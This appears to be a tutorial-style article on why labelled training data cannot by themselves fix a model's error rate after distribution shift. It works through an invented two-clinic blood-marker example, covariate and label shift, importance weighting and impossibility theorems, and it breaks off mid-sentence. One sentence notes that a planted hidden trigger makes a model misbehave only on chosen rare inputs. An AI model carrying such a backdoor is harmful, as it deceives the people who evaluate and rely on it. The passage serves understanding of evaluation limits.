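# Deployment risk under distribution shift: the assumptions that connect training data to deployment

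## Risk, samples and the two distributions

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to train or test a predictive model and the cases it is applied to in use. For example, a diagnostic model built from one hospital's records may be used at a second hospital with older patients, or a spam filter tuned on last year's mail may be used to sort this year's. The model's error rate can change even though the model itself has not. Deployment risk is the model's average loss in the new setting, and whoever decides on a release usually wants to know it before any outcomes from that setting exist.

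Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, illustrate the problem with heart-disease records from hospitals in Budapest and Long Beach, California. The Budapest patients are younger on average, and a linear classifier fitted to their age and cholesterol data fits the Long Beach patients poorly. Readers can check this because the data include the Long Beach diagnoses, but a clinic about to install a model doesn't yet have diagnoses for the patients it will be used on.

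### Risk

Write x for the input, y for the outcome and f for the model, a fixed rule that turns x into a prediction f(x). A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on how bad a prediction is once the outcome is in. The simplest is 0-1 loss: 1 for a wrong prediction, 0 for a right one. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of input and outcome. Risk is the expected loss under that distribution:

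R_P(f) = E_P[ℓ(f(x), y)] = Σ P(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y), summing over all pairs (x, y).

With 0-1 loss, risk is the error rate. Risk depends on both the model and the distribution, so a model's error rate is defined only for a specified distribution. The reference distribution, P, supplied the labelled samples for training or evaluation. The deployment distribution, Q, is the one the model is used on. The same model f has risk R_P under P and R_Q under Q.

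Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes R_Q as R_P plus a term for the effect of changing distributions. This is true by definition, since the extra term is the difference between the two risks. It is still useful because classical learning theory covers the gap between risk on a sample and R_P but does not address the extra term.

In an invented example, a clinic has records for 1,000 patients, each showing whether a blood marker was positive and whether the patient had a certain disease.

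| | Ill | Healthy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker positive | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Marker negative | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The model predicts disease whenever the marker is positive. It is wrong about the 40 healthy patients with a positive marker and the 40 ill patients with a negative one, so it errs on 80 patients in 1,000. If we assume for now that these proportions are exact under P, R_P is 8%.

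The model's error rates by row are 20% for marker-positive patients (40 of 200) and 5% for marker-negative patients (40 of 800). By column, they are 20% for the ill and 5% for the healthy. The two pairs match only because the example has as many marker-positive patients as ill ones. They measure different things, and one pair could stay the same at a new clinic while the other changes.

The risk also depends on the choice of loss. 0-1 loss counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, which few doctors would accept. If a missed case has a loss of 10 and a false alarm a loss of 1, the risk becomes 0.44 per patient. This figure is just as hard to carry over to another clinic.

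### What a held-out test set measures

Suppose the 1,000 patients are a random sample from P and played no part in building the model. Each patient's 0-1 loss is then 1 with probability R_P and 0 otherwise, and the share of errors in the sample is an unbiased estimate of R_P. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the standard deviation of this estimate as the square root of R_P(1 − R_P)/n, where n is the number of test cases, so halving the standard deviation takes four times as many cases.

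For the clinic, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.86 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 6.3% to 9.7%. With 100,000 patients and the same error rate, the interval would shrink to about 0.17 points on either side of the estimate.

An evaluator can also use the formula to choose a sample size before knowing the error rate. The variance is largest when the model errs half the time, and in that worst case 10,000 samples bring two standard deviations down to one percentage point. That calculation relies on a bell-curve approximation. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any sample size, but it requires about 15,000 samples for a comparable guarantee. Neither number depends on how complicated the model is or what its inputs look like, which is why testing on held-out data is so popular.

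It does depend on independent draws. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the same standard-error formula to tests of language models and shows that it can understate the error when questions come in groups. In DROP, a reading-comprehension test, many questions concern the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage tends to fail several at once. Allowing for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on the same data. Repeat visits by the same patients would likewise make the clinic's interval too narrow.

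Reusing a test set causes a different problem. If a team tries 20 models on the same patients and keeps the best scorer, that model's score is probably due partly to luck as well as skill. If the team adjusts a model after seeing its score, it no longer has a held-out set. Both mistakes are common. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

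All of these troubles have remedies that stay within P: more patients, fresh patients, or a standard error that respects the grouping.

### Too few samples, or the wrong distribution

Miller's formulas assume that the test questions are drawn at random from a larger, unseen population of questions, and the interval describes only that population. In the clinic's case, "8%, give or take 1.7 points" applies only to patients like those who supplied the records. Records from ten million more such patients would determine R_P to several decimal places but leave R_Q as uncertain as before.

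Econometricians have separated these two kinds of ignorance since Tjalling Koopmans distinguished them in 1949. He imagined an observer who already knows the full distribution behind the data, a device that Manski quotes and builds on in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*. Anything this observer still doesn't know is an identification problem. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces estimation problems but does not solve identification problems.

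A quantity is identified when, given unlimited data, only one value is compatible with the assumptions and the observable distributions. Labelled samples from P identify R_P but not R_Q, because very different deployment distributions are compatible with the same samples. To draw conclusions about R_Q from data from P, an evaluator needs a connecting assumption, which is a claim about how P and Q are related.

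*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that better data can help with identification problems where more data cannot, and gives missing outcomes as a simple and very important example. A clinic has this problem when it can see its patients' markers but not yet their diagnoses.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a startup that lost money by confusing the two problems while developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Samples from healthy older men were harder to get than samples from patients, so the company used students on a university campus as its healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. A large held-out test set with the same composition would have confirmed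 the high score with a small error bar. Adding more students would have narrowed the error bar without making the controls any more like healthy older men.

Language models often involve a third distribution, because the evaluation prompts resemble neither the training data nor the deployment traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the usual pre-release test prompts as handwritten, synthetic, or selected from real traffic for being difficult or adversarial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-frequency measure, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. Kaur notes that those queries represent ordinary use, so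 the test prompts could differ greatly from them and still resemble what real attackers type.

Training prompts also differ from the prompts models receive in deployment. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, fine-tuned models on real prompts from one period, user group or region and tested them on prompts from another. They compared these models with others whose fine-tuning data included the test setting. The models without that data lost 73% of the head-to-head comparisons on average, as judged by another language model. A safety score from handwritten prompts estimates risk under the distribution of handwritten prompts, which is P for that score.

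### Two ways to split a distribution

Most connecting assumptions say that some part of the distribution stays put, so it helps to know what the parts are. Any joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y).

The first form multiplies how common each input is by how likely each outcome is given that input. The second multiplies how common each outcome is by how likely each input is given that outcome. For example, 4% of the patients are ill but marker-negative. The first form gives this figure as 80% (marker-negative) times 5% (ill, given a negative marker), and the second as 20% (ill) times 20% (marker-negative, given illness).

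Three standard kinds of shift follow from these factors.

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. A new clinic might receive more marker-positive patients, while 80% of marker-positive patients are still ill and 5% of marker-negative patients are.
- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. The disease might be more common at the new clinic, while the marker is still positive in 80% of the ill and 5% of the healthy.
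- Concept shift: P(y|x) itself changes. Perhaps the new clinic's laboratory uses a different threshold, or the definition of the disease has been widened.

The shifts in the list can overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that covariate shift usually involves no assumption about P(y) or P(x|y), and that both will generally change. Label shift also generally changes P(y|x). For example, if only 10% of visitors to a screening site are ill and the marker responds to the disease exactly as before, then of 1,000 visitors, 80 are ill with a positive marker and 45 are healthy with one. A positive marker now means illness 64% of the time instead of 80%. By the bare definition this is also a concept shift, though neither the disease nor the test has changed.

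Some authors define "concept shift" more narrowly. *Shift Happens* (2021), following a taxonomy by Moreno-Torres and colleagues, uses the term only when the relation between x and y changes while P(x) or P(y) stays fixed. In practice, the important decision for an evaluator is which factor to assume constant.

### The new clinic

The model now goes to a second clinic, where half of all patients are marker-positive, against 20% at the first. The second clinic has no outcome data yet. The higher rate could come from sicker patients or from a change in who gets referred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift.

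An evaluator in this position may have other things to work with besides the labelled samples from P:

- Inputs from Q without outcomes. As Kouw and Loog observe, these are usually obtainable when labels are not. They show how far the inputs have moved, and some methods use them to reweight the old samples.
- Labelled data from several environments, meaning known distributions such as different hospitals, regions or years. These show which relations held from one place to the next and which broke.
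- Causal knowledge. *Environment and Distribution Shift* treats label shift as the natural assumption where the outcome causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift as the natural one where the input causes the outcome.
- A simulator that produces cases resembling deployment. Williams and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and let the unreleased model write the next reply.
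- Outcomes after release. These are samples from Q itself, and they arrive only after real patients or users have met the model.

The second clinic has only the first of these. Its evaluator knows that the model will predict disease for half the patients, but not how many of those predictions will be right.

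## Why training samples alone do not determine deployment risk

The first clinic's records and the second clinic's marker rate do not determine the model's error rate at the second clinic. Two possible deployment distributions can give the evaluator exactly the same data but give the model different error rates. Any formula that estimates the error rate from the data returns the same answer for both distributions, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

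Two worlds that produce the same training samples can differ in how often the cases the model gets wrong occur in deployment, or in the outcomes for the same inputs.

### A region that training data rarely reach

Suppose a model is wrong on every input in some region A and right on all others, so that R_P = P(A) and R_Q = Q(A). Under P, one case in 10,000 falls in A, so R_P is 0.01%. If Q is identical to P, R_Q is also 0.01%. If half of all deployment cases fall in A, R_Q is 50%, even though the outcome given the input is the same as before. P(A) therefore puts no limit on Q(A).

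A finite sample makes matters worse, because 1,000 random cases have about a 90% chance (0.9999 to the power of 1,000) of including none from A. The evaluator would then see a perfect score, whichever world the model would be deployed in. Someone who plants a hidden trigger, so that a model misbehaves only on chosen inputs, deliberately creates a region like A.

Unlabelled inputs from Q can help. If the evaluator has some labelled cases from A and sees that half of the new inputs fall in A, they can derive the 50%, provided outcomes in A have not changed. This requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case possible under Q also has positive probability under P. Zhao proves that without overlap, a model can make errors that no training sample would reveal. Suppose P(A) is zero and Q(A) is positive, and take two labelling rules that agree outside A and give opposite labels on A. Both rules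 produce the same training data. Each prediction on A is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so under one of them the model errs on at least half of A. If A makes up 30% of deployment, that is at least 15 percentage points of overall error.

### The same inputs with different outcomes

The other kind of pair keeps the input distribution the same and changes the outcomes. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier for pictures of cats and dogs, where everything people used to call a cat is now called a dog, and vice versa. With two possible outcomes and 0-1 loss, each correct prediction becomes an error and each error becomes correct, so R_Q = 1 − R_P. The first clinic's 8% error rate would become 92%. A monitor for unusual inputs would not detect this change, because it checks only the inputs.

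The argument works for any error rate, not only for a complete flip. For any r between 0 and 1, the outcome under Q could agree with the model's prediction with probability 1 − r at every input. R_Q would then equal r, whatever the distribution of inputs. The evaluator's data (labelled samples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q) look the same for every r. No estimate is less than 50 percentage points from both r = 0 and r = 1, so any estimator misses by 50 points or more at least half the time for at least one of these values. Always answering "50%" without using the data would do just as well in the worst case.

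*Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) shows how to estimate a model's risk on Q without any labels from Q. The method assumes that each input has three parts that are independent given the outcome, such as three laboratory tests with unrelated errors, and that the loss is a sum over those parts. The pattern of agreement among the parts then determines how accurate each one is, even if Q is nothing like P, but it doesn't determine which class is which. The paper gives the example of a digit classifier for which the meanings of 0 and 1 are swapped after training. The method therefore reports the lowest risk over all ways of naming the classes, which the paper calls the optimistic risk. A two-class model with an error rate of 92% would get the same report as one with 8%. Exact recovery is impossible with only two parts, so it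 is also impossible for the clinic, which has one marker.

### Any error rate fits the second clinic

Let a be the share of marker-positive patients at the second clinic who are ill, and b the share of marker-negative patients who are ill. Half of the patients are marker-positive and the model predicts disease for exactly those, so

R_Q = 0.5 · (1 − a) + 0.5 · b.

The marker rate fixes the two weights of 0.5. It puts no restriction on a or b.

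| What the second clinic might be like | a | b | R_Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marker is never wrong | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A marker result means what it meant before | 80% | 5% | 12.5% |
| The disease is more common and affects the marker as before | 96% | 24% | 14% |
| The marker has nothing to do with the disease | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The old outcomes are reversed | 20% | 95% | 87.5% |
| The marker is always wrong | 0% | 100% | 100% |

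Every row is compatible with the first clinic's records and with a marker rate of 50% at the second, and intermediate values of a and b give the remaining error rates. Another million marker readings from the second clinic would confirm the 50% rate but would not rule out any row. The last two rows look absurd to anyone who knows what a blood marker is, but the evaluator brings that knowledge from outside the data.

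### When the data do fix the error rate

The formula for R_Q suggests that the missing information is Q(y|x), the distribution of the outcome given the input in deployment. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) makes this precise in Proposition 1. If the evaluator knows all of P and the distribution of inputs under Q, the deployment error of an arbitrary classifier is identified if and only if Q(y|x) is.

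If only one Q(y|x) is possible, the evaluator can compute any classifier's error from it. Conversely, suppose two candidates, Q and Q′, have the same inputs but differ in the chance of illness for some inputs that occur. A classifier that predicts "healthy" where illness is more likely under Q than under Q′, and "ill" where it is less likely, errs more often under Q on each of those inputs. Its error rate therefore differs between Q and Q′, even though the data are the same for both.

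The qualifier "for an arbitrary classifier" is needed because one particular model's error can be identified even when Q(y|x) is not. The clinic model's error depends only on the difference a − b, since R_Q = 0.5 − 0.5 · (a − b). Suppose a doctor is sure that illness is 75 points more common among marker-positive patients than among marker-negative ones, as at the first clinic, but doesn't know either rate. The model's error must then be 12.5%, although a could be anything from 75% to 100%. But the error of a model that calls every patient ill could still be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%.

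It follows that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift (Corollary 1). The evaluator has the same data under covariate shift and label shift, the second and third rows of the table, so a method that correctly returns an error of 12.5% under covariate shift also returns 12.5% under label shift, where the true error is 14%. The size of this gap depends on the model. For the model that calls everyone ill, the error is 57.5% under covariate shift and 40% under label shift.

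Garg and colleagues illustrate the corollary with two overlapping bell curves, one for each class, and write that covariate shift and label shift give different errors for every classifier. This claim is slightly too strong, because of a sign error in their appendix. At the clinic, calling everyone ill gives a higher error under covariate shift than under label shift, while calling everyone healthy gives a lower one (42.5% against 60%). The same reversal occurs with the bell curves, so as the threshold moves from calling everyone ill to calling everyone healthy, the two errors must be equal at some point. The corollary still holds, because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

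The result rules out an estimator that works on every shift, but an estimator can still work well on the shifts that suit it. Garg and colleagues go on to propose one and say that it must fail on other shifts.

### Learning a new model for deployment

So far the model has been fixed. A team might instead use the inputs from Q to train a better one, a task known as domain adaptation. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions are enough for that. Their learner receives labelled samples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and has to produce a classifier. It succeeds if, with high probability, the classifier's error under Q is close to that of the best classifier in some chosen class H. They examined three conditions:

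- Covariate shift.
- A small distance between the two input distributions. The distance considers only regions where two classifiers from H disagree, and is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of such a region under P and under Q.
- A good joint predictor, meaning that some single classifier in H has low error under both P and Q.

Earlier work had shown that training samples are enough to learn a predictor with low deployment risk if the training and deployment input distributions are close and some single predictor does well on both domains. Ben-David and colleagues proved that assuming covariate shift does not make up for dropping either condition.

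The proof for a small distance uses consecutively numbered points on a line. Training inputs fall only on odd-numbered points and deployment inputs only on even-numbered ones. H consists of thresholds, which predict 1 to the left of some position and 0 to the right. Because the odd and even points alternate, every interval holds almost the same share of each, and packing the points more tightly makes the distance arbitrarily small. All the odd points have outcome 0, while the even points are either all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no input occurs under both distributions, so none can have conflicting outcomes. Whatever classifier the learner produces, its deployment error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them, even though H contains a nearly perfect classifier for each.

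A second example shows that a decent joint predictor can exist without the learner being able to identify it. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with outcome 1 below 0.7, outcome 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and outcome 1 above 0.9. The deployment inputs all lie above 0.9, alternating with the training inputs there. If the deployment outcomes are all 1, predicting 1 everywhere is wrong on 20% of training cases and no deployment cases. If they are all 0, predicting 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it is wrong on 10% of training cases and no deployment cases. Narrowing the last two intervals would reduce these training errors, but the learner still could not tell whether the deployment outcomes are 1 or 0.

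Ben-David and colleagues use almost the same pair of worlds to argue against a popular remedy, giving more weight to the training cases that most resemble deployment. In this example, those are the cases above 0.9, so the learner predicts 1 everywhere. It makes no errors in one world and is wrong on every case in the other. A learner that ignores the deployment inputs chooses the threshold at 0.7 and gets the opposite result in each world.

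The alternating points don't contradict Garg and colleagues, who count covariate shift among the assumptions that identify the error but also assume overlap and complete knowledge of P. Ben-David and colleagues note that their examples could have overlap too, if every missing point received a tiny probability under P, but a learner with a finite sample would still almost never see those points. They also argue that real tasks resemble these seemingly contrived examples, because there are so many possible inputs that the same one is unlikely to appear in both samples, in which case covariate shift excludes nothing.

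The clinic has only two possible inputs and hundreds of records for each, so covariate shift is very informative if it holds there. With photographs or free text, nearly every input is new, and covariate shift is of little use without a further assumption about how similar inputs must behave. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the number of samples a learner needs grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how P and Q are related. They also found settings in which most of those samples can be unlabelled inputs from Q, which are much easier to obtain.

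*A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) lists seven such hardness results. Five include an impossibility, and in all five the learner has no labels from deployment. The other two allow labels and concern how much data the learner needs.

### Learning a good model and measuring a fixed one

These theorems are about learning, though they are sometimes quoted as if they were about evaluation. A learner must find a classifier nearly as good as the best in H, however well or badly the best performs, while an evaluator must estimate the risk of one given model. Either task can be possible when the other is not.

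In the earlier example of alternating points, a threshold in the middle of the line predicts 1 for half of the deployment cases and 0 for the other half. It is therefore wrong on exactly half of them, whether the outcomes are all 0 or all 1. The evaluator can state the threshold's risk exactly, but no learner can be sure of achieving a lower risk.

For the opposite case, suppose everyone knows the correct rule for deployment, but an unknown share of outcomes, below one half, is reversed at random. The rule is still the best available classifier, but its error rate could be 1% or 49%, and measuring it would require labelled outcomes.

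Labels from Q make the evaluator's job the easier of the two, because the sample sizes for a held-out test set apply unchanged. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) finds a similar division for models that output a set of possible answers and must include the right one at a promised rate for each class. Under unrestricted shift, unlabelled inputs show how the features have moved, but setting the thresholds requires a labelled audit of deployment cases.

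The two-world proof and Proposition 1 are the relevant results for deciding whether to release an existing model. The Ben-David theorems matter more to a team that hopes to repair the model using unlabelled data.

### The objection that nature is not adversarial

*Environment and Distribution Shift* calls extreme shifts, such as all cats becoming dogs, rare and describes the usual case as slow change. For example, camera lenses wear, and most of the news stays the same from one day to the next. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) argues that worst-case perturbations may be too conservative for many real applications. If so, an evaluator who plans for any error from 0% to 100% will release no models, even ones that would have worked.

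The claim that nature is not adversarial is probably right for most deployments. But the two-world proof holds even if flips are rare, because the data are the same with and without one. Anyone who dismisses the flip must therefore be relying on something other than the data. This makes the claim itself a connecting assumption, and a vague one. At least two groups of researchers have made it precise, and their versions give quite different answers for the second clinic.

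One possible assumption is that shifts are random. *Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) models a shift as the sum of many small, random changes in the population and its surroundings. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) applies a model of this type to studies repeated at several sites. It divides the possible cases into many small groups, equally probable under P, multiplies each group's probability by its own random factor, and rescales the results to total 1, which gives Q. As the groups get smaller, the distribution of any quantity's average under Q approaches a bell curve centered on its average under P. The width of the curve is the quantity's standard deviation under P times a number s, the strength of the shift. Because s is the same for every quantity, an evaluator can estimate it from an observable quantity and apply it to the loss.

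For the clinic, the marker has a standard deviation of 0.4 per patient under P and its rate has moved by 0.3, which suggests an s of about 0.75. The model's error rate at the second clinic then centres on 12.5%, the covariate-shift figure, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. This estimate is very rough, because the bell curve is meant for small shifts and a single observed movement is weak evidence for s. Still, it shows that a "random" shift of this size would leave the error rate very uncertain.

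The assumption also looks doubtful here, because a jump in the marker rate from 20% to 50% suggests one large cause, such as a new referral rule, more than many small ones. Making the assumption explicit lets people raise such doubts and look for evidence. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026), which uses the random-shift model, points to diagnostics for testing it on real data. Bansak and colleagues' approach predicted with substantially lower squared error than existing methods on data from both asylum-seeker resettlement and early childhood education, which is good evidence that it works for similar shifts.

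Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, take "not adversarial" to mean that the true outcomes were not chosen to make this particular model look bad. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on training inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on deployment inputs. They then assume that the model's error rises by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. Leaving out sampling error, this gives

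R_Q ≤ R_P + (disagreement with the critic under Q − disagreement under P).

The most damaging critic in the clinic example calls every patient healthy. It disagrees with the model about marker-positive patients, who make up 20% of the first clinic and 50% of the second. The disagreement grows by 30 percentage points, so R_Q is at most 38%. The risks in the covariate-shift and label-shift rows of the table fall within this bound. The 87.5% risk in the reversed-outcomes row exceeds it because the assumption excludes that case.

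In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments on image datasets, the bound held in nearly every case, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The few violations involved one type of learned representation, for which they had expected problems. They also acknowledge that anyone who uses an estimator because it did well on past benchmarks implicitly assumes that its unstated conditions will hold next time. Their own condition is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. For the clinic, the condition is that the error rate will rise by no more than 30 points. A few hundred diagnoses from the second clinic could refute this if the true rate were well above 38%.

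## Assuming that one part of the distribution stays the same

Any error rate from 0% to 100% is consistent with the second clinic's data. Assuming either covariate shift or label shift narrows that range to a single number. Each assumption keeps one factor of the joint distribution fixed, and the evaluator estimates the rest from the second clinic's inputs. The evaluator then reweights the first clinic's labelled patients to estimate the error rate at the second.

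### Reweighting by inputs

Under covariate shift, Q(y|x) equals P(y|x). The evaluator can therefore replace the unknown factor with the known one, then multiply and divide by P(x):

R_Q = Σ Q(x) · Q(y|x) · ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ Q(x) · P(y|x) · ℓ(f(x), y)

= Σ P(x, y) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · ℓ(f(x), y)

= E_P[w(x) · ℓ(f(x), y)], with w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

The ratio w(x) is the importance weight. Given labelled samples from P, the estimate of R_Q is the average of weight times loss.

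At the clinic, marker-positive patients go from 20% to 50% of the total, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Marker-negative patients go from 80% to 50%, so each gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The model's 40 false alarms now count as 100 errors and its 40 missed cases count as 25. That makes 125 errors per 1,000 patients, or 12.5%.

Counting works for a marker with two values but not for photographs or long medical records, where almost every input is unique. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, gives a way to get the weights from a classifier. Mix equal numbers of inputs from P and Q and train a classifier to tell which distribution each one came from. By Bayes' rule, the probability r(x) that input x came from P is P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)), which equals 1/(1 + w(x)). Hence

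w(x) = 1/r(x) − 1.

If each clinic contributes 1,000 patients, the mixture has 200 marker-positive patients from the first clinic and 500 from the second. A marker-positive patient came from the first clinic with probability 2/7, so the weight is 7/2 − 1 = 2.5, as before. The method needs accurate probabilities, so a classifier that usually predicts the right clinic but is overconfident will still produce bad weights.

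Kouw and Loog describe several alternatives. One estimates the two input distributions separately and divides one by the other. Others choose the weights directly to make the weighted old inputs as similar as possible to the new ones. These methods also let the evaluator penalise very uneven weights.

### Overlap and effective sample size

If an input occurs under Q but never under P, there is no labelled case to reweight. Comparing the variables one at a time can miss this problem. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with two variables that each range from −1 to 1, where the outcome is 1 whenever the second variable is positive. The two variables always have opposite signs under P and the same sign under Q. Each variable on its own has exactly the same distribution in both settings, yet no input from Q could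 have come from P. A model that predicts 1 when the first variable is negative is as accurate on P as one that predicts 1 when the second is positive, since both are always right there, but the first model is wrong on every case from Q and the second is still always right.

Johansson and colleagues add that overlap becomes less likely as the number of features grows. This is a problem for the classifier method, because evaluators need it when inputs have many features.

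Weak overlap causes trouble too, because a few patients then carry most of the weight. The effective sample size is a rough measure of how many equally weighted patients would be as informative:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

With equal weights, the effective sample size is n. At the clinic, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 1,562.5, so the effective sample size of the 1,000 patients is about 640. If only 10 of the 1,000 belonged to a group that makes up half of all deployment cases, each of the 10 would get a weight of 50, and the effective sample size would fall to about 40.

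The formula doesn't account for which patients the model gets wrong. At the clinic, most of the weighted errors come from marker-positive patients, who have large weights, so the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, higher than the 1.3 that 640 equally weighted patients would give.

Collecting more data from P usually helps, but not always at the standard rate. Kouw and Loog report that a classifier trained with importance weights converges only if the expected squared weight is finite. It can be infinite even with overlap, for example when P and Q are normal distributions with the same mean and Q has at least twice the variance of P. A fixed model's weighted error can then also have infinite variance, which makes the usual error bars invalid.

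Kouw and Loog also point out that weighting matters less for training when the class of models contains the correct rule, because unweighted training will find that rule if it has enough data. Weighting still matters for evaluation, because a model's average loss depends on how common each input is, however good the model is.

### Reweighting by outcomes

Under label shift, P(x|y) stays the same and the weight depends on the outcome instead:

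R_Q = E_P[v(y) · ℓ(f(x), y)], with v(y) = Q(y)/P(y).

The evaluator can't compute v(y) directly, because nobody has seen outcomes from Q. But the model's predictions on the new inputs are available. If the inputs for each outcome look the same as before, the model also makes each prediction as often as before for that outcome. So for every possible prediction k,

Q(f(x) = k) = Σ P(f(x) = k, y) · v(y), summing over outcomes y.

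The probabilities P(f(x) = k, y) form the model's confusion matrix, which the evaluator can estimate from the old labelled data. At the clinic there are two equations, one for each prediction:

0.16 · v(ill) + 0.04 · v(healthy) = 0.5

0.04 · v(ill) + 0.76 · v(healthy) = 0.5

The solution is v(ill) = 3 and v(healthy) = 0.5. Since 20% of the first clinic's patients were ill, the implied share of ill patients at the second clinic is 60%. The 40 missed cases count as 120 errors and the 40 false alarms count as 20, which gives 140 errors per 1,000 patients, or 14%.

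When there are as many possible predictions as outcomes, the equations have a single solution only if the confusion matrix is invertible. With two outcomes, the model must therefore predict disease at different rates for ill and healthy people. A model that predicts disease for everyone does not, so its predictions can't be used to estimate how common the disease is. An evaluator can still estimate that model's error by using a different classifier, such as the marker rule, to recover the disease rate.

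A nearly singular matrix is almost as bad, because it magnifies small measurement errors. The share of ill patients is the new rate of positive predictions minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. At the clinic the divisor is 0.75. If the marker were positive in 30% of the ill and 25% of the healthy, the divisor would be 0.05, and a one-point error in the measured rate of positive predictions would move the estimated share of ill patients by 20 points. As remedies, Kouw and Loog describe using the model's predicted probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers, and shrinking the estimated weights towards 1 when data are scarce.

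### The same data under both assumptions

The two calculations use the same records and the same marker rate.

| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all patients who are ill | 42.5% | 60% |
| Marker-positive patients who are ill | 80% | 96% |
| False alarms, as a share of all patients | 10% | 2% |
| Missed cases, as a share of all patients | 2.5% | 12% |
| Error rate | 12.5% | 14% |
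| Risk if a missed case costs 10 and a false alarm 1 | 0.35 | 1.22 |

The error rates differ by only 1.5 points, but most errors are false alarms under covariate shift and missed cases under label shift. With the unequal costs in the last row, the first clinic's risk was 0.44 per patient. Moving to the second clinic would reduce that risk under covariate shift and almost triple it under label shift.

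The clinic example is a two-valued version of the bell-curve example from Garg and colleagues. They write α for the share of outcome 0 in the old data and β for its share in the new data. In the clinic, outcome 0 means healthy, so α = 0.8 and β = 0.4. The label-shift weights β/α and (1 − β)/(1 − α) are then the same 0.5 and 3.

The data can't show which assumption holds, but outside information could. A reliable regional figure for how common the disease is among such patients would favor covariate shift if it were near 42.5% and label shift if it were near 60%. Diagnoses for 50 marker-positive patients would also help, since about 40 would be ill under covariate shift and 48 under label shift. The evaluator might also prefer label shift because the disease produces the marker. But the real figures might match neither assumption.

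### Wider shifts that remain identified

Covariate shift and label shift are both restrictive assumptions, so researchers have looked for weaker ones that still give a single answer. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, let the outcome and a few features change together in any way. Their assumption, sparse joint shift, is that there is some set of at most m features such that, given those features and the outcome, the distribution of all the other features stays the same. In their example, a company predicts which customers will leave. Departures rise in some states and fall in others, but among customers with the same state and outcome, the other features are distributed as before.

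Suppose the clinics also recorded age group, and the disease became more common only in patients over 60. The label-shift equations then hold within each age group, so we can calculate the share of each group that is ill from its marker rate.

That is easy if the evaluator knows that age is the feature to condition on. If not, the data must also rule out every other set of m features. Chen and colleagues prove that the data can do this under a linear independence condition. For two outcomes, the condition means that the features outside both the true set and the rival set must still help to tell the outcomes apart. The two sets can contain up to 2m features, so the evaluator needs at least 2m + 1 in total. The clinic has only one feature, and letting it shift freely with the outcome would leave the error rate unrestricted.

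The SEES estimator looks for weights that depend on the outcome and only a few features, and that make the reweighted old inputs match the new ones. It then applies those weights to the losses to estimate performance. On datasets with natural shifts, it reduced the error in estimated performance by up to 66% compared with standard approaches. This best-case result suggests that joint shifts of this kind occur outside simulations.

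Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, relax label shift differently. They observe that after COVID-19 arrived, the symptoms of patients with a given disease could change. Their assumption allows such changes as long as they follow the same pattern for every outcome:

Q(x|y) = h(x) · P(x|y), with the same function h for all y.

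Label shift is the special case in which h is always 1. For the general case, Lang and Liu prove that the data identify both h and the new outcome frequencies under three conditions:

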